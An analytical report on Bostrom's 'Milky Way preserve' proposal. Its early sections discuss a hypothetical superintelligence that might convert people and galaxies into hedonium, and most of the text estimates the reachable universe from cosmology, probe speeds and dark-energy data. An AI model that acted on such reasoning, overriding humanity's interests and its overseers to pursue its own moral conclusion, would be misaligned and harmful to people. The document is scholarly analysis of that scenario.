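# How Much of the Reachable Universe a Protected Human Domain Would Need

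## Bostrom's proposal to reserve one galaxy for humanity

The Milky Way preserve is a proposal that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in a few sentences of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that would far surpass people in almost every kind of thinking. Such a machine could eventually send probes to other galaxies and use their matter and energy. Bostrom suggested that it turn almost all of these resources into whatever is morally best and leave one galaxy, the Milky Way, to humanity. He thought this would spare people most of a terrible sacrifice while giving up only a tiny fraction of the possible moral value.

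Whether Bostrom was right depends partly on how many galaxies there are to divide and how much a human population uses, and partly on ethics.

### A machine that does what is right

Whoever builds a superintelligence has to give it a goal, and people have never agreed on what is good. The mathematician Olle Häggström describes one way around this in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). A superintelligence might work out what is objectively right, which people so far have not done, and its makers would design it to adopt the answer as its own values. Bostrom calls this goal "moral rightness". In case there are no objective moral truths, the makers can add a fallback, such as an instruction to shut down.

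Nobody knows the answer in advance, though, and it may be bad for people. Bostrom's example is hedonistic utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines ethical hedonism as the view that all and only pleasure and pain have ethical significance. The utilitarian part adds that an action is right if and only if no other feasible action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering, so even an action that achieves 99.999 percent of the best possible balance is wrong.

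If the theory is true and the superintelligence knows it, the superintelligence has reason to look for the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram and per second. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) defines *hedonium* as this arrangement. Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 essay, according to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry. In an earlier chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how a machine might make hedonium. It would first build *computronium*, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and then use it to run minds in a state of euphoria. To save resources, it would remove every faculty that pleasure does not require, possibly including memory, language and sensory perception, which would leave little besides reward circuitry. It might also simulate what remains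 only coarsely, look up the results of common computations instead of repeating them, or have many minds share most of their underlying machinery.

Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so the machine would have better uses for the matter in them, and Bostrom writes that the likely result is that "we all die". Turning people into *uploads*, human minds run as software on a computer, would not help. An upload still carries the memory, senses and language that the machine is trying to cut, and Bostrom points out that simulating an existing human brain is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

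No one knows how large the gap in efficiency would be, and the figures in the literature are invented for illustration. *Absolutist AI* (2023) supposes that the resources that make a hundred humans happy could instead make a million "super-beneficiaries" ten times happier, producing a hundred thousand times as much happiness. The term super-beneficiary comes from *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020), which uses it for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The paper describes nine routes to such beings. For instance, digital minds could need fewer resources than people to stay alive, think thousands of times faster, or feel pleasures as strong as the worst human pains. Several of the routes work just as well if well-being consists in satisfied preferences or in achievement and friendship, so the threat to people remains even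 if hedonism is false.

It does shrink if the true morality is not a maximizing one. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes hypothetical AIs with something like Kant's ethics, which would have a duty not to lie to people or kill them but would not necessarily care whether people flourished. Humanity might survive under such AIs without any preserve. Bostrom also considered a less demanding goal, under which the machine does what humanity would want as long as that is morally permissible. This goal gives no protection if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, because it permits only the best action.

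The proposal also requires that the makers can choose the goal a superintelligence ends up pursuing. Häggström is skeptical that any sufficiently intelligent machine would discover the true morality and act on it, whatever goal it started with, but he takes the possibility seriously. If it would, and if hedonistic utilitarianism is the true morality, then building a superintelligence is enough to doom everyone, and its makers could not reserve a galaxy for humanity. Otherwise, the makers have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe. Häggström quotes Bostrom's answer to that choice and calls it "an astonishing compromise".

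### What the passage proposes

Bostrom first points out that the hedonium plan would take away people's ordinary lives and also the far longer and richer ones that a friendly superintelligence could give them. He then observes that the superintelligence could achieve "a nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)" while people gave up much less. It would convert almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium, "everything except a small preserve, say the Milky Way". That would leave "a hundred billion galaxies" for pleasure, though the number that probes could actually reach is lower. In the preserve, humans and nonhuman animals would build civilizations that could last for billions of years, and might grow into "beatific posthuman spirits".

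As the word "say" indicates, Bostrom offers the Milky Way only as an example of a small region, and he does not calculate what its inhabitants would need. In this report, the *preserve* is the region left to humanity, whatever its size, and the *optimizer* is the superintelligence that uses everything outside the preserve to produce moral value. The preserve's *share* is its resources divided by all reachable resources. On Bostrom's figures, a preserve of one galaxy has a share of about one in a hundred billion, counting in galaxies.

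To get from a small share to a small moral loss, "in fractional terms", takes one more assumption, which the passage leaves unstated: that the optimizer's output is proportional to its resources, so that twice as many galaxies give twice as much good. Write $s$ for the share, $v$ for the moral value that the optimizer gets from a unit of resources, and $h$ for the value of a unit of resources in human hands. With no preserve the total is $v$ per unit. With one, it is $(1-s)v + sh$. The fraction lost is therefore

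$$s\left(1 - \frac{h}{v}\right).$$

If life in the preserve has no value, the fraction lost equals the preserve's share. If the people there are happy, the fraction lost is slightly smaller. If the preserve contained more suffering than pleasure, $h$ would be negative and the loss would exceed the share by an amount limited only by how bad conditions became.

Bostrom admits that, by the theory's strict definition, creating a universe with a preserve in it is wrong because such a universe is only second best. Someone who prefers it, as he says he is inclined to, cannot have an "unconditional lexically dominant preference" for acting permissibly, meaning a preference that would never trade away any amount of morality for any benefit of another kind. Bostrom holds that one can lack this preference and still place great weight on morality. Häggström doubts this, arguing that what happens in the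 other galaxies has no bearing on the choice about this one. Seth Baum and Andrea Owe have made a proposal similar to Bostrom's.

Bostrom also gives a purely moral argument for the preserve. If people would never agree to build a machine that kills them, campaigning for that machine produces no hedonium. A slightly less ambitious plan with a better chance of adoption may do more good. On Bostrom's numbers, the preserve uses one part in a hundred billion of the resources. If value is proportional to resources, the compromise has the higher expected value as soon as it improves the odds of adoption by more than about that proportion. This seems the more robust of his two arguments, since it doesn't require anyone to put their own interests ahead of the greater good.

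### Three claims

The passage moves quickly, and it runs together three claims that need separate support:

- The preserve is a small share of the resources within reach.
- A share that small is enough for humans to flourish.
- Giving up that share is a small moral loss.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. If probes could only ever reach ten galaxies, the Milky Way would be a tenth of what is reachable, which is not a small share, but life inside it would be no worse. If the reachable galaxies do number a hundred billion but the human population doubles every thousand years, one galaxy is still a tiny share, but before long it would be too small for everyone.

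The moral claim is also independent of the other two. People might flourish on a tiny share while the hedonium that their one galaxy could have held outweighs, in absolute terms, all the happiness in human history. If human lives are instead worth as much per unit of resources as anything the optimizer could make, then $h$ equals $v$ in the formula above, and the moral loss is zero even if humanity keeps the whole universe. Some disagreements have little to do with size. Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 24* (2015), asked an online reading group whether a "spatial compromise between morality and selfishness" was likely to be very good. Another member replied in the discussion that some moralities could not coexist even in different galaxies. If one party values noble struggle and the other counts suffering as an evil that nothing offsets, the second party will object to the first party's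 galaxy wherever it is.

In their later paper, Shulman and Bostrom put numbers on a similar bargain. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. By the standard of a total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's well-being, they rate the split as about 99.99 percent as good as the best option. That figure is one minus the human share, and it assumes that value is proportional to resources. By the standard of an ordinary human, they say the split "may" be more than 90 percent as desirable as having everything. This figure is instead a judgment about how soon human wants run out, which Shulman and Bostrom base on the astronomical wealth that digital minds would create.

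That judgment also can't be applied directly to the Milky Way, because 0.01 percent of Bostrom's hundred billion galaxies is ten million galaxies. Someone could accept that people would be more than 90 percent satisfied with ten million galaxies and still be unsure whether they would be as satisfied with one.

Shulman and Bostrom recommend the split partly as insurance. Nobody can be sure which moral theory is right, and several parties will have a say in the outcome, so it seems wise to accept a lower chance of either extreme outcome to make a result that does well by both standards more likely. They think such a future is easier to describe than to keep stable once digital minds vastly outnumber the people it protects.

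### The quantities

Numbers of this size are easier to handle as powers of ten. A hundred billion is a one followed by eleven zeros, or $10^{11}$, and one part in a hundred billion is $10^{-11}$. Multiplying two powers of ten means adding their exponents.

A light-year is the distance light travels in a year, 9.46 trillion kilometers. NASA's *Goddard Glossary* puts the nearest star beyond the Sun at about 4.25 light-years away, and NASA's *The Milky Way* gives the galaxy a width of more than 100,000 light-years. A message sent across the preserve at the speed of light would therefore take more than 100,000 years, many times the length of recorded history. *How many stars are in the Milky Way?*, by the European Space Agency scientist Jos de Bruijne, estimates that the galaxy contains 100 to 400 billion stars (1 to 4 times $10^{11}$). The range is wide because astronomers have to extrapolate.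 The agency's Gaia spacecraft has mapped 1.7 billion stars, less than 2 percent of even the lower figure.

The size of a share depends on the unit used to measure it. If a hundred billion galaxies each held a hundred billion stars, there would be $10^{22}$ stars to divide, and one galaxy would hold $10^{-11}$ of them. But the Milky Way is larger than most galaxies, so its share of the stars is bigger than its share of the galaxies. If the average galaxy held a tenth as many stars as the Milky Way, the Milky Way's share would be $10^{-10}$ when measured in stars. Power, meaning energy used per second, is a third possible unit, and often a better one for measuring what a population consumes.

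The calculation has a numerator, a denominator and a starting time. One can set the numerator, which is what the preserve holds, by naming a region, as Bostrom did, or by multiplying the number of people (or uploads) by what each uses. The two methods can give very different amounts.

Bostrom's conclusion would hold even if his figure for the number of reachable galaxies were much too high. If the true number were ten times smaller, one galaxy would be $10^{-10}$ of the total. The Milky Way would make up 1 percent only if there were a hundred reachable galaxies, a billionth of his figure.

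The starting time matters because space is expanding and distant galaxies keep passing permanently out of reach. Probes that leave later can reach fewer of them, so the total against which a preserve is measured shrinks with delay. This loss provides a benchmark for how much a preserve takes from the optimizer. Setting aside one average galaxy deprives the optimizer of as much as a delay that puts one average galaxy out of reach, but people can live in the galaxy that is set aside.

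## How much of the universe can be reached

Galaxies move out of reach because the space between them is expanding, and the expansion is accelerating. Cosmologists describe this expansion with the *scale factor*, $a(t)$, the ratio of any very large distance at time $t$ to the same distance today. The scale factor is 1 now. When it reaches 2, two galaxies that are now a billion light-years apart will be two billion light-years apart. Gravity holds smaller structures together, so the Milky Way and the Local Group, the collection of 55 galaxies that includes it, do not expand.

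Cosmologists often divide out the expansion of the universe because changing distances are hard to reason with. The *comoving distance* to a galaxy is its actual distance at some moment divided by the scale factor at that moment. Far galaxies stay at nearly fixed comoving positions, so we can ask which ones a traveler will eventually pass. The distances below are comoving, so they equal ordinary distances today.

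### Why light has a farthest reach

In a short time $dt$, light crosses a distance $c\,dt$, where $c$ is the speed of light. Dividing by $a(t)$ converts this to comoving distance. Adding up the pieces from today, $t_0$, to the infinite future gives the farthest that a signal leaving now can ever get:

$$R = \int_{t_0}^{\infty} \frac{c\,dt}{a(t)}$$

If the universe stopped expanding today, $a$ would stay at 1 and $R$ would be infinite. If $a$ instead doubles at regular intervals, light makes half as much headway among the galaxies in each interval as in the one before. $R$ is then finite, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to 2.

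*Standard cosmology*, the model that physicists call ΛCDM, comes close to the second case. In this model the expansion rate depends on what space contains:

$$\left(\frac{1}{a}\frac{da}{dt}\right)^2 = H_0^2\left(\frac{\Omega_M}{a^3} + \Omega_\Lambda\right)$$

Here $H_0$ is today's expansion rate, and $\Omega_M$ and $\Omega_\Lambda$ are the fractions of today's energy in matter and in dark energy, the unknown form of energy that accelerates the expansion. Radiation adds about a hundredth of a percent, which is negligible here. Matter thins out as space grows while dark energy keeps the same density, so eventually only the dark energy term is significant, and distances then double every 12 billion years.

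The philosopher Toby Ord works through the consequences in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), with $c/H_0$ equal to 14.4 billion light-years, $\Omega_M = 0.308$ and $\Omega_\Lambda = 0.692$. Substituting $u = 1/a$ turns the integral for $R$ into one that anybody can check with a calculator:

$$R = \frac{c}{H_0}\int_0^1 \frac{du}{\sqrt{\Omega_M u^3 + \Omega_\Lambda}}$$

The function inside the integral falls from 1.20 at $u = 0$ to 1 at $u = 1$, so $R$ is between 14.4 and 17.3 billion light-years. The integral comes to about 1.146, which makes $R$ about 16.5 billion light-years. The physicist S. Jay Olson gets 16.6 billion in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022). *A Map of the Universe*, by Gott, Jurić and colleagues, uses older measurements of the same parameters and gives 4,740 megaparsecs, or about 15.5 billion light-years (a megaparsec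 is 3.26 million light-years). A sphere of that radius has 18 percent less volume than Ord's, a negligible difference for an estimate in powers of ten. Dark energy that changed over time could make a larger difference.

### What lies inside the sphere

Ord calls the sphere with this radius the *affectable universe*, since nothing anyone does from now on can have an effect outside it. People often confuse it with the *observable universe*, which is everything from which light has had time to reach us since the Big Bang. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light-years and 22 times the volume of the affectable universe. Less than 5 percent of the galaxies observable today are therefore still affectable, and no traveler can now reach the rest.

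Light sent from here can reach some galaxies that are receding faster than light, because the expansion also carries the beam along once it has covered part of the distance. Galaxies recede faster than light when they are more than 14.4 billion light-years away. Another common mistake is to treat that distance as the limit of what can be reached, which leaves out about a third of the affectable universe by volume.

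Nearly all the reachable galaxies would still be shining when a traveler arrived, which matters because a burned-out galaxy would be of little use. Ord calculates that a traveler moving at light speed, or at any constant fraction of it, gets to half of the galaxies it can reach within 30 billion years and to 99 percent within 100 billion. Many of today's stars would be gone by then, but the smallest stars burn for trillions of years.

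The number of galaxies in the affectable universe depends on how small an object counts as a galaxy. Ord takes the density of galaxies from *The Evolution of Galaxy Number Density at z < 8 and its Implications* (2016), in which Conselice, Wilkinson and colleagues combined many surveys of galaxy masses. They extended the curves that earlier studies had fitted to the survey data down to galaxies whose stars total a million times the mass of the Sun. They stopped there because most lighter objects nearby are star clusters or debris from collisions. Their formula gives about 0.03 galaxies per cubic megaparsec today. The affectable universe has a volume of $5.4 \times 10^{11}$ cubic megaparsecs, so it contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, which Ord rounds to 20 billion because of the uncertainty. The same density puts about 400 billion galaxies in the observable universe.

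Conselice and colleagues are also known for a much larger number, two trillion galaxies. That total covers the observable universe as telescopes see it, so it counts the most distant galaxies as they were more than ten billion years ago. There were more small galaxies then, and many have since merged. Probes launched now would find galaxies as they are today or later, so the two trillion figure is irrelevant to how much the optimizer could use.

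The count depends heavily on the cutoff at a million solar masses. Xu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *PAC in DESI. I. Galaxy Stellar Mass Function into the 10^6M⊙ Frontier*, counted dwarf galaxies by measuring how many faint objects in deep images cluster around galaxies whose distances are known. This let them include galaxies too faint for individual distance measurements, down to about 200,000 solar masses for blue galaxies and 2 million for red ones. They found that the numbers rise steeply toward lower masses. If the slopes they measured continue, lowering the cutoff tenfold multiplies the number of blue galaxies by about 3.5 and the number of red ones by about 30. A follow-up paper, *PAC in DESI. II. Galaxy-halo connection into the 10^6M⊙ frontier* (2026), agrees with these counts and attributes the lower numbers in shallower surveys to an unusually empty region around our galaxy.

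Counting small enough dwarf galaxies could therefore bring the number of affectable galaxies to a hundred billion, but it would add little to the resources available to the optimizer. A galaxy at the million-solar-mass cutoff has roughly a hundred-thousandth of the Milky Way's mass in stars, and Ord remarks that finding many more faint galaxies would make the average galaxy "less impressive". The Milky Way would then be a smaller share of the galaxies but still hold about the same share of the resources.

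Stars are a more consistent unit than galaxies. Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains between $10^{21}$ and $10^{23}$ stars. From the measured brightness of galaxies, Gott and colleagues estimate between 2.6 and 5 billion stars per cubic megaparsec. That density gives $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ to $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ stars in the affectable universe, near the bottom of Ord's range. Their figure of 200 billion stars for the Milky Way is about $10^{-10}$ of that total, twice the Milky Way's share of the galaxies.

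The Milky Way's share is larger still when measured by power. Ord lists the Milky Way's light at $4 \times 10^{37}$ watts and that of the affectable universe at $4 \times 10^{46}$ watts, a ratio of $10^{-9}$. These rounded figures fit poorly with the star counts, because they imply that the average galaxy emits only a twentieth as much light as ours. The estimate from Gott and colleagues seems the better guide, but any value between $5 \times 10^{-11}$ and $10^{-9}$ would be reasonable for the Milky Way's share of the affectable universe, depending on the unit.

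None of these units covers everything. About 98 percent of all matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows whether a civilization could use either. If the optimizer could collect the gas, the total would grow, and a preserve defined by its stars would be a smaller share of it.

### Traveling slower than light

Probes with mass cannot travel at the speed of light, so the *reachable region*, the part of the affectable universe that probes of a given speed can reach, is always smaller than the whole. In the simplest case, a probe keeps a constant fraction $F$ of light speed relative to the galaxies it is passing. It always covers $F$ times the distance light would have covered in the same time, so its farthest reach is $F \times 16.5$ billion light-years. Because volume grows with the cube of the radius, a fraction $F^3$ of the galaxies in the affectable universe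 are within reach. At half the speed of light, this is one eighth, or 2.5 billion galaxies. At a tenth, it is one thousandth, or 20 million.

Keeping a probe's speed constant is difficult because, as the universe expands, the momentum of anything moving through space falls in inverse proportion to the scale factor. Light becomes redder as it loses momentum, while a probe slows down. By the time distances have doubled, about 11 billion years from now, a probe launched today at 50 percent of light speed would be moving at only 28 percent. One launched at 99 percent would still be moving at 96 percent, because at that speed a large loss of momentum reduces its speed only slightly.

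In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how far such coasting probes would get. They wanted to show that a civilization not far beyond our own could send a self-copying machine to every galaxy within reach. They assumed a launcher that stays at home and a 30-gram machine that has to stop when it arrives. Braking limits the speed, since the probe must carry its braking fuel across intergalactic space. With nuclear fission, stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light takes a probe of about 31 tons at launch, and stopping it from 80 percent takes 32 million tons. So they matched each kind of rocket to a speed it could stop from: 50 percent of light speed for fission, 80 percent for fusion and 99 percent for antimatter.

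The probes reach 1.24, 2.33 and 4.09 billion parsecs respectively, or about 4.0, 7.6 and 13.3 billion light-years. Armstrong and Sandberg count $1.16 \times 10^8$, $7.62 \times 10^8$ and $4.13 \times 10^9$ galaxies within those distances. Going from 50 to 99 percent of light speed slightly less than doubles the speed but multiplies the number of galaxies by 36, while the cube rule would give a factor of less than 8.

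The gap between the two methods is widest for slow probes. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) compares a probe that launches at half the speed of light and only coasts with one that stops along the way to regain its original speed. Stopping once every billion years takes the probe 86 percent farther. Continual boosts take it 90 percent farther, to 2.36 billion parsecs instead of 1.24, so it can reach nearly seven times the volume. That distance is half of the 4.71 billion parsecs he gives for light, as the cube rule assumes. The gain in distance is 61 percent at 80 percent of light speed, and only about 14 percent at 99 percent.

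Launching new probes from settled galaxies seems to fit the preserve proposal better than sending each probe straight to its target, because the optimizer means to use every galaxy it can reach and would be building in the nearby ones anyway. Armstrong and Sandberg send probes directly because detours take time, during which more galaxies move out of reach. In Olson's model, each newly settled galaxy sends a craft to every other galaxy within some range, and in simulations the frontier as a whole moves outward at a nearly constant speed. Sandberg suggests that stops about 100 megaparsecs apart may be reasonable, given how galaxies are spread along the edges of large empty regions. At half the speed of light, each leg takes around 650 million years, and stopping this often is enough to get most of the benefit.

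The stops would not reduce the reach much either. Olson treats the 16.5 billion light-years as a travel budget, and a delay subtracts the distance light could have crossed in that time. A journey to the edge of the reachable region at half the speed of light would take about 25 legs of this length. If each stop lasted a million years, together they would use less than 0.2 percent of the budget. A constant speed therefore seems the better assumption for an optimizer that settles as it goes, and the coasting figures are useful as a cautious lower estimate.

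Olson finds that if the frontier moves at close to light speed, seven eighths of the final volume lies so far out that no signal from it will ever reach home. A superintelligence that cared only about its home galaxy would have no reason to settle those regions. An optimizer trying to produce as much pleasure as possible, wherever it occurs, would value them as much as any others. Leaving them out would reduce the total from 20 billion galaxies to 2.5 billion.

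### The Milky Way's share at different speeds

Part of the difference between Ord's numbers and those of Armstrong and Sandberg comes from which galaxies they count, rather than from assumptions about travel. Armstrong and Sandberg count only "bright" galaxies, using Gott and colleagues' figure of 170 billion for the observable universe. That figure covers galaxies brighter than a standard reference brightness, which lie 4.1 megaparsecs apart on average. Ord includes dwarf galaxies and finds more than twice as many galaxies in the same volume.

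The bright count has some merit for judging what one galaxy is worth. In blue light the Milky Way is about 1.3 times as bright as the reference galaxy, so the count compares it with galaxies of its own size or larger. But the count leaves out all the starlight from fainter galaxies, which the optimizer could also use. The table gives the Milky Way's share both ways. The last column applies Ord's density (20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe) to every row, so only the distance varies.

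| Probe speed | Farthest reach (billion light-years) | Galaxies reached | Milky Way's share | Share at Ord's density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light speed (upper limit) | 16.5 | 17.5 to 20 billion | $5 \times 10^{-11}$ | $5 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| 99%, coasting | 13.3 | 4.13 billion (bright only) | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 80%, coasting | 7.6 | 762 million (bright only) | $1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $5 \times 10^{-10}$ |
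| 50%, coasting | 4.0 | 116 million (bright only) | $9 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 50%, constant | 8.3 | 2.5 billion | $4 \times 10^{-10}$ | $4 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 10%, constant | 1.7 | 20 million | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ |

Bostrom's "hundred billion galaxies" is too high for every row of the table. Even at the speed of light, it is too high by a factor of 5 or 6. For coasting probes, the factor is about 24 at 99 percent of light speed, 130 at 80 percent and 860 at 50 percent. At a constant tenth of light speed, it is 5,000. The figure looks like a round number for the observable universe, where it would be about right for bright galaxies. Ord notes that many discussions treat the observable universe as the limit on everything.

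Bostrom gives better numbers earlier in the same book, *Superintelligence*, in a passage that LessWrong carries under the title *How Big Is the Cosmic Endowment*. He estimates that self-copying probes could reach about $6 \times 10^{18}$ stars at 50 percent of light speed and $2 \times 10^{20}$ at 99 percent. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn gave the rounded range of $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ in 2020, according to an EA Forum entry edited by Pablo (2022).

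The two star counts differ by a factor of 33. Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts at the same speeds differ by a factor of 36, whereas the cube rule would give a factor of 8. Bostrom therefore probably multiplied the coasting-probe results by about 50 billion stars per galaxy. If so, the book's estimate for very fast probes is about 4 billion galaxies.

These star counts probably also overstate the Milky Way's share of the reachable stars. With 100 to 400 billion stars, it would hold between $5 \times 10^{-10}$ and $2 \times 10^{-9}$ of the stars that probes can reach at 99 percent of light speed, and between $2 \times 10^{-8}$ and $7 \times 10^{-8}$ at 50 percent, all less than one part in ten million. Fifty billion stars is a low figure for galaxies as bright as ours, and the density from Gott and colleagues would put four to seven times as many stars in the region reachable at 99 percent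 of light speed.

### When probes are too slow to leave

The share is no longer tiny if probes are too slow to leave the Milky Way. A probe leaving from Earth's position needs about 0.2 percent of light speed, or 600 kilometers per second, to escape the galaxy's gravity. If nothing could travel that fast, the Milky Way would be all anyone could reach, so a preserve of one galaxy would have a share of 1 and the optimizer would get nothing.

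Ord mentions ways around this limit. A civilization could settle its way outward to places where the galaxy's pull is weaker, or use the stars that drift between galaxies as stepping stones. But probes that only just escape would not get far. One that left at 0.25 percent of light speed would slow to 0.15 percent as it escaped the galaxy's gravity. It might get no farther than the rest of the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way, Andromeda and many dwarf galaxies. The Milky Way is one of 55 galaxies in the group but has far more than one fifty-fifth of its stars.

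The cube rule is not reliable at these speeds, because it assumes that galaxies are spread evenly. Their spread is roughly even only over distances of 300 million light-years or more, and getting that far takes about 2 percent of light speed. At 2 percent, the rule gives 160,000 galaxies and a share of $6 \times 10^{-6}$. At lower speeds, the answer depends on which galaxies are nearby.

The rule still gives a rough estimate of how slow probes would have to be for the Milky Way to make up 1 percent of what they can reach. If we count galaxies, the speed is 0.17 percent of light speed, which is too slow to escape the Milky Way from here. It rises to just under half a percent if we count starlight instead and use Ord's higher figure for the Milky Way's share. The slowest of Armstrong and Sandberg's designs is a hundred times faster than that.

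## How evolving dark energy and other civilizations would change the total

The reach of 16.5 billion light-years assumes that dark energy keeps the same density forever. Treating everything within that distance as available assumes that nobody else is settling galaxies. Astronomers have recently found some evidence against the first assumption. The second is harder to test, but if others are settling galaxies, the Milky Way's share of what is available to us could be thousands of times larger.

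### Dark energy and the reach of light

Cosmologists describe dark energy by its *equation-of-state parameter*, $w$, which is its pressure divided by its energy density. *ΛCDM* (Turner 2025) explains that $w$ determines how the density changes as space expands. If $w$ is constant, the density is proportional to $a^{-3(1+w)}$, where $a$ is the scale factor. Matter has almost no pressure, so its $w$ is 0 and its density falls as $a^{-3}$. If $w = -1$, as in standard cosmology, the exponent is zero and the density stays constant.

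The integral for the farthest reach of light becomes

$$R = \frac{c}{H_0}\int_0^1 \frac{du}{\sqrt{\Omega_M u^3 + \Omega_\Lambda u^{3(1+w)}}}$$

Values of $u$ near zero represent the far future, when the matter term is negligible and the integrand behaves like $u^{-3(1+w)/2}$. The integral is finite only if $w$ is below $-1/3$, which is also the condition for dark energy to accelerate the expansion.

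If $w$ is below $-1$, the density of dark energy rises over time, and physicists call it *phantom* energy. Light cannot travel as far as it would in standard cosmology, and the expansion rate becomes infinite after a finite time, in what is called the Big Rip. With $w$ fixed at $-1.1$, this would happen in about 115 billion years. A few hundred million years before the Big Rip, dark energy would overcome the Milky Way's gravity and pull the galaxy apart. Planets and atoms would be torn apart later.

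If the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density is between $-1$ and $-1/3$, dark energy becomes less dense as the universe expands but still accelerates the expansion. The reach is then finite but larger than with a cosmological constant. If the ratio is above $-1/3$, light can eventually reach any galaxy, and so can probes that regain their speed at each stop. A probe that only coasts would still have a limited range.

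Turner puts the uncertainty in a constant $w$ at $\pm 0.03$ to $\pm 0.1$ around $-1$. Even a difference of 0.1 would change the reach only to 14.3 or 19.4 billion light-years, and the Milky Way's share of the galaxies would stay between $3 \times 10^{-11}$ and $8 \times 10^{-11}$. A $w$ that changes over time could matter much more, and recent surveys have found hints of one.

### What the DESI survey found

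The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Anchordoqui and Lüst (2026), in *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal*, describe how it measures the expansion of the universe. Sound waves crossed the hot plasma of the early universe until it cooled, leaving matter slightly clumped at a characteristic distance of about 147 megaparsecs, or 480 million light-years. Astronomers use the same spacing between galaxies as a ruler. Its apparent size across the sky gives the distance to the galaxies, and its extent along the line of sight gives the expansion rate when their light set out.

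DESI had recorded about 30 million objects by its third year. Its 2025 results divided them into seven distance ranges, the farthest so remote that its light left when the universe was less than a fifth of its present size. These measurements fit standard cosmology well by themselves, but a tension appears when cosmologists combine them with the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. A changing $w$ then fits better than a constant one at 3.1 sigma. If standard cosmology were true, chance would produce a discrepancy this large about once in 500 tries.

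Adding supernova data raises or lowers this figure depending on the catalog. These supernovae all explode with nearly the same brightness, so fainter ones are farther away. Anchordoqui and Lüst list the 2025 results as 2.8 sigma with the PantheonPlus catalog, 3.8 with Union3 and 4.2 with the catalog from the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project. Physicists usually wait for 5 sigma before they announce a discovery. Astronomers have since recalibrated all three catalogs, and the results now agree closely, at 3.2 to 3.3 sigma.

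*Supernovae Unite* (2026) merges two of the catalogs into a set of 2,884 supernovae and combines it with other data, including DESI's. The combined data favor evolving dark energy at 2.5 or 3.1 sigma, depending on the statistical method. The preference is only weak in a Bayesian comparison, which penalizes a model for its extra adjustable numbers. The Dark Energy Survey's measurements, without DESI, give 3.2 sigma, or 2.4 with the recalibrated supernovae.

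DESI has now completed a five-year map, and Lee (2026) shows part of it in *The Largest 3D Map of the Universe Is Shaking Cosmology*. The dark energy results from the map are due in 2027 and do not seem to have appeared as of early December 2026. They should help show whether dark energy is evolving, but more galaxies will not settle whether the supernova catalogs contain errors. Gialamas (2026) reports in *Evolving dark energy after DESI* that leaving out the 194 nearest supernovae removed most of the evidence for evolution in DESI's first-year data. In the three-year data, that evidence no longer depends on supernovae alone.

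### The trouble with extrapolating

All of these figures come from fitting one formula, $w = w_0 + w_a(1-a)$, where $w_0$ is the value today and $w_a$ sets how fast $w$ changes. Turner's version of the best fit has $w_0$ near $-0.7$ and $w_a$ near $-1$. Dark energy would then have been phantom energy early on, peaked in density when the universe was two thirds of its present size, and thinned out since. Turner objects that this matches no known kind of energy, and that we would be living at a very special moment, shortly after dark energy appeared and as it fades away.

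The phantom phase may be an artifact of the formula, which makes $w$ a straight line in $a$. If $w$ has risen quickly of late, a line that follows the rise must reach low values in the past. Gialamas found that models in which $w$ was exactly $-1$ until recently fit the first-year data equally well. In all of these models, dark energy recently lost about 10 percent of its density, which seems to be the robust part of the result.

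The formula is an even worse guide to the future, because a negative $w_a$ makes $w$ grow without limit. If we extrapolate Turner's best fit anyway, dark energy would fall to about a fifth of its present density by the time distances have doubled, and would become negligible soon afterward. Light sent today would pass the old limit of 16.5 billion light-years after about 30 billion years. It would have covered ten times the volume of the affectable universe after 100 billion years, and more than 400 times that volume after a trillion years, when the smallest stars would still be burning.

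In *Revisiting cosmic acceleration with DESI BAO*, Wang, Yu and Wu (2025) used the same formula to argue that cosmic acceleration has already peaked. Most of their data combinations support this only weakly, at a little more than 1 sigma, and the one with PantheonPlus is inconclusive. Even if acceleration is declining, dark energy could still fade to nothing, level off or turn negative.

### A universe that collapses

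In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) replaced the formula with a physical model. In this model, dark energy is a field whose energy depends on its value, as a ball's energy depends on its height on a hill. The expansion of space acts as friction, holding the field near the top for billions of years, so $w$ stays close to $-1$. The field recently began to roll down toward a valley.

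What happens next depends on the height of the valley floor. If the floor is above zero, some dark energy remains and the universe expands forever. If it is below zero, its negative energy eventually cancels the positive energy of the thinning matter. Expansion then stops, and the universe contracts toward a "big crunch".

The fit to DESI, microwave background and supernova data gave a 93.8 percent probability that the floor of the field's potential energy is below zero. That includes an 81.6 percent probability that the potential energy is already negative today and a 12.2 percent probability that it becomes negative later. The remaining 6.2 percent is the probability of endless expansion.

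The 93.8 percent figure assumes that the model is right and depends on which parameter values the physicists considered plausible beforehand, so it is not the overall probability that the universe will collapse. The best-fitting version of the model is in the 6.2 percent that expands forever, but it needs the field to start extraordinarily close to the hilltop, and nobody has explained why it would. The fit used the Dark Energy Survey supernova data from before recalibration, when they gave the strongest signal. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a collapse a "remote possibility", which seems closer to a fair overall estimate.

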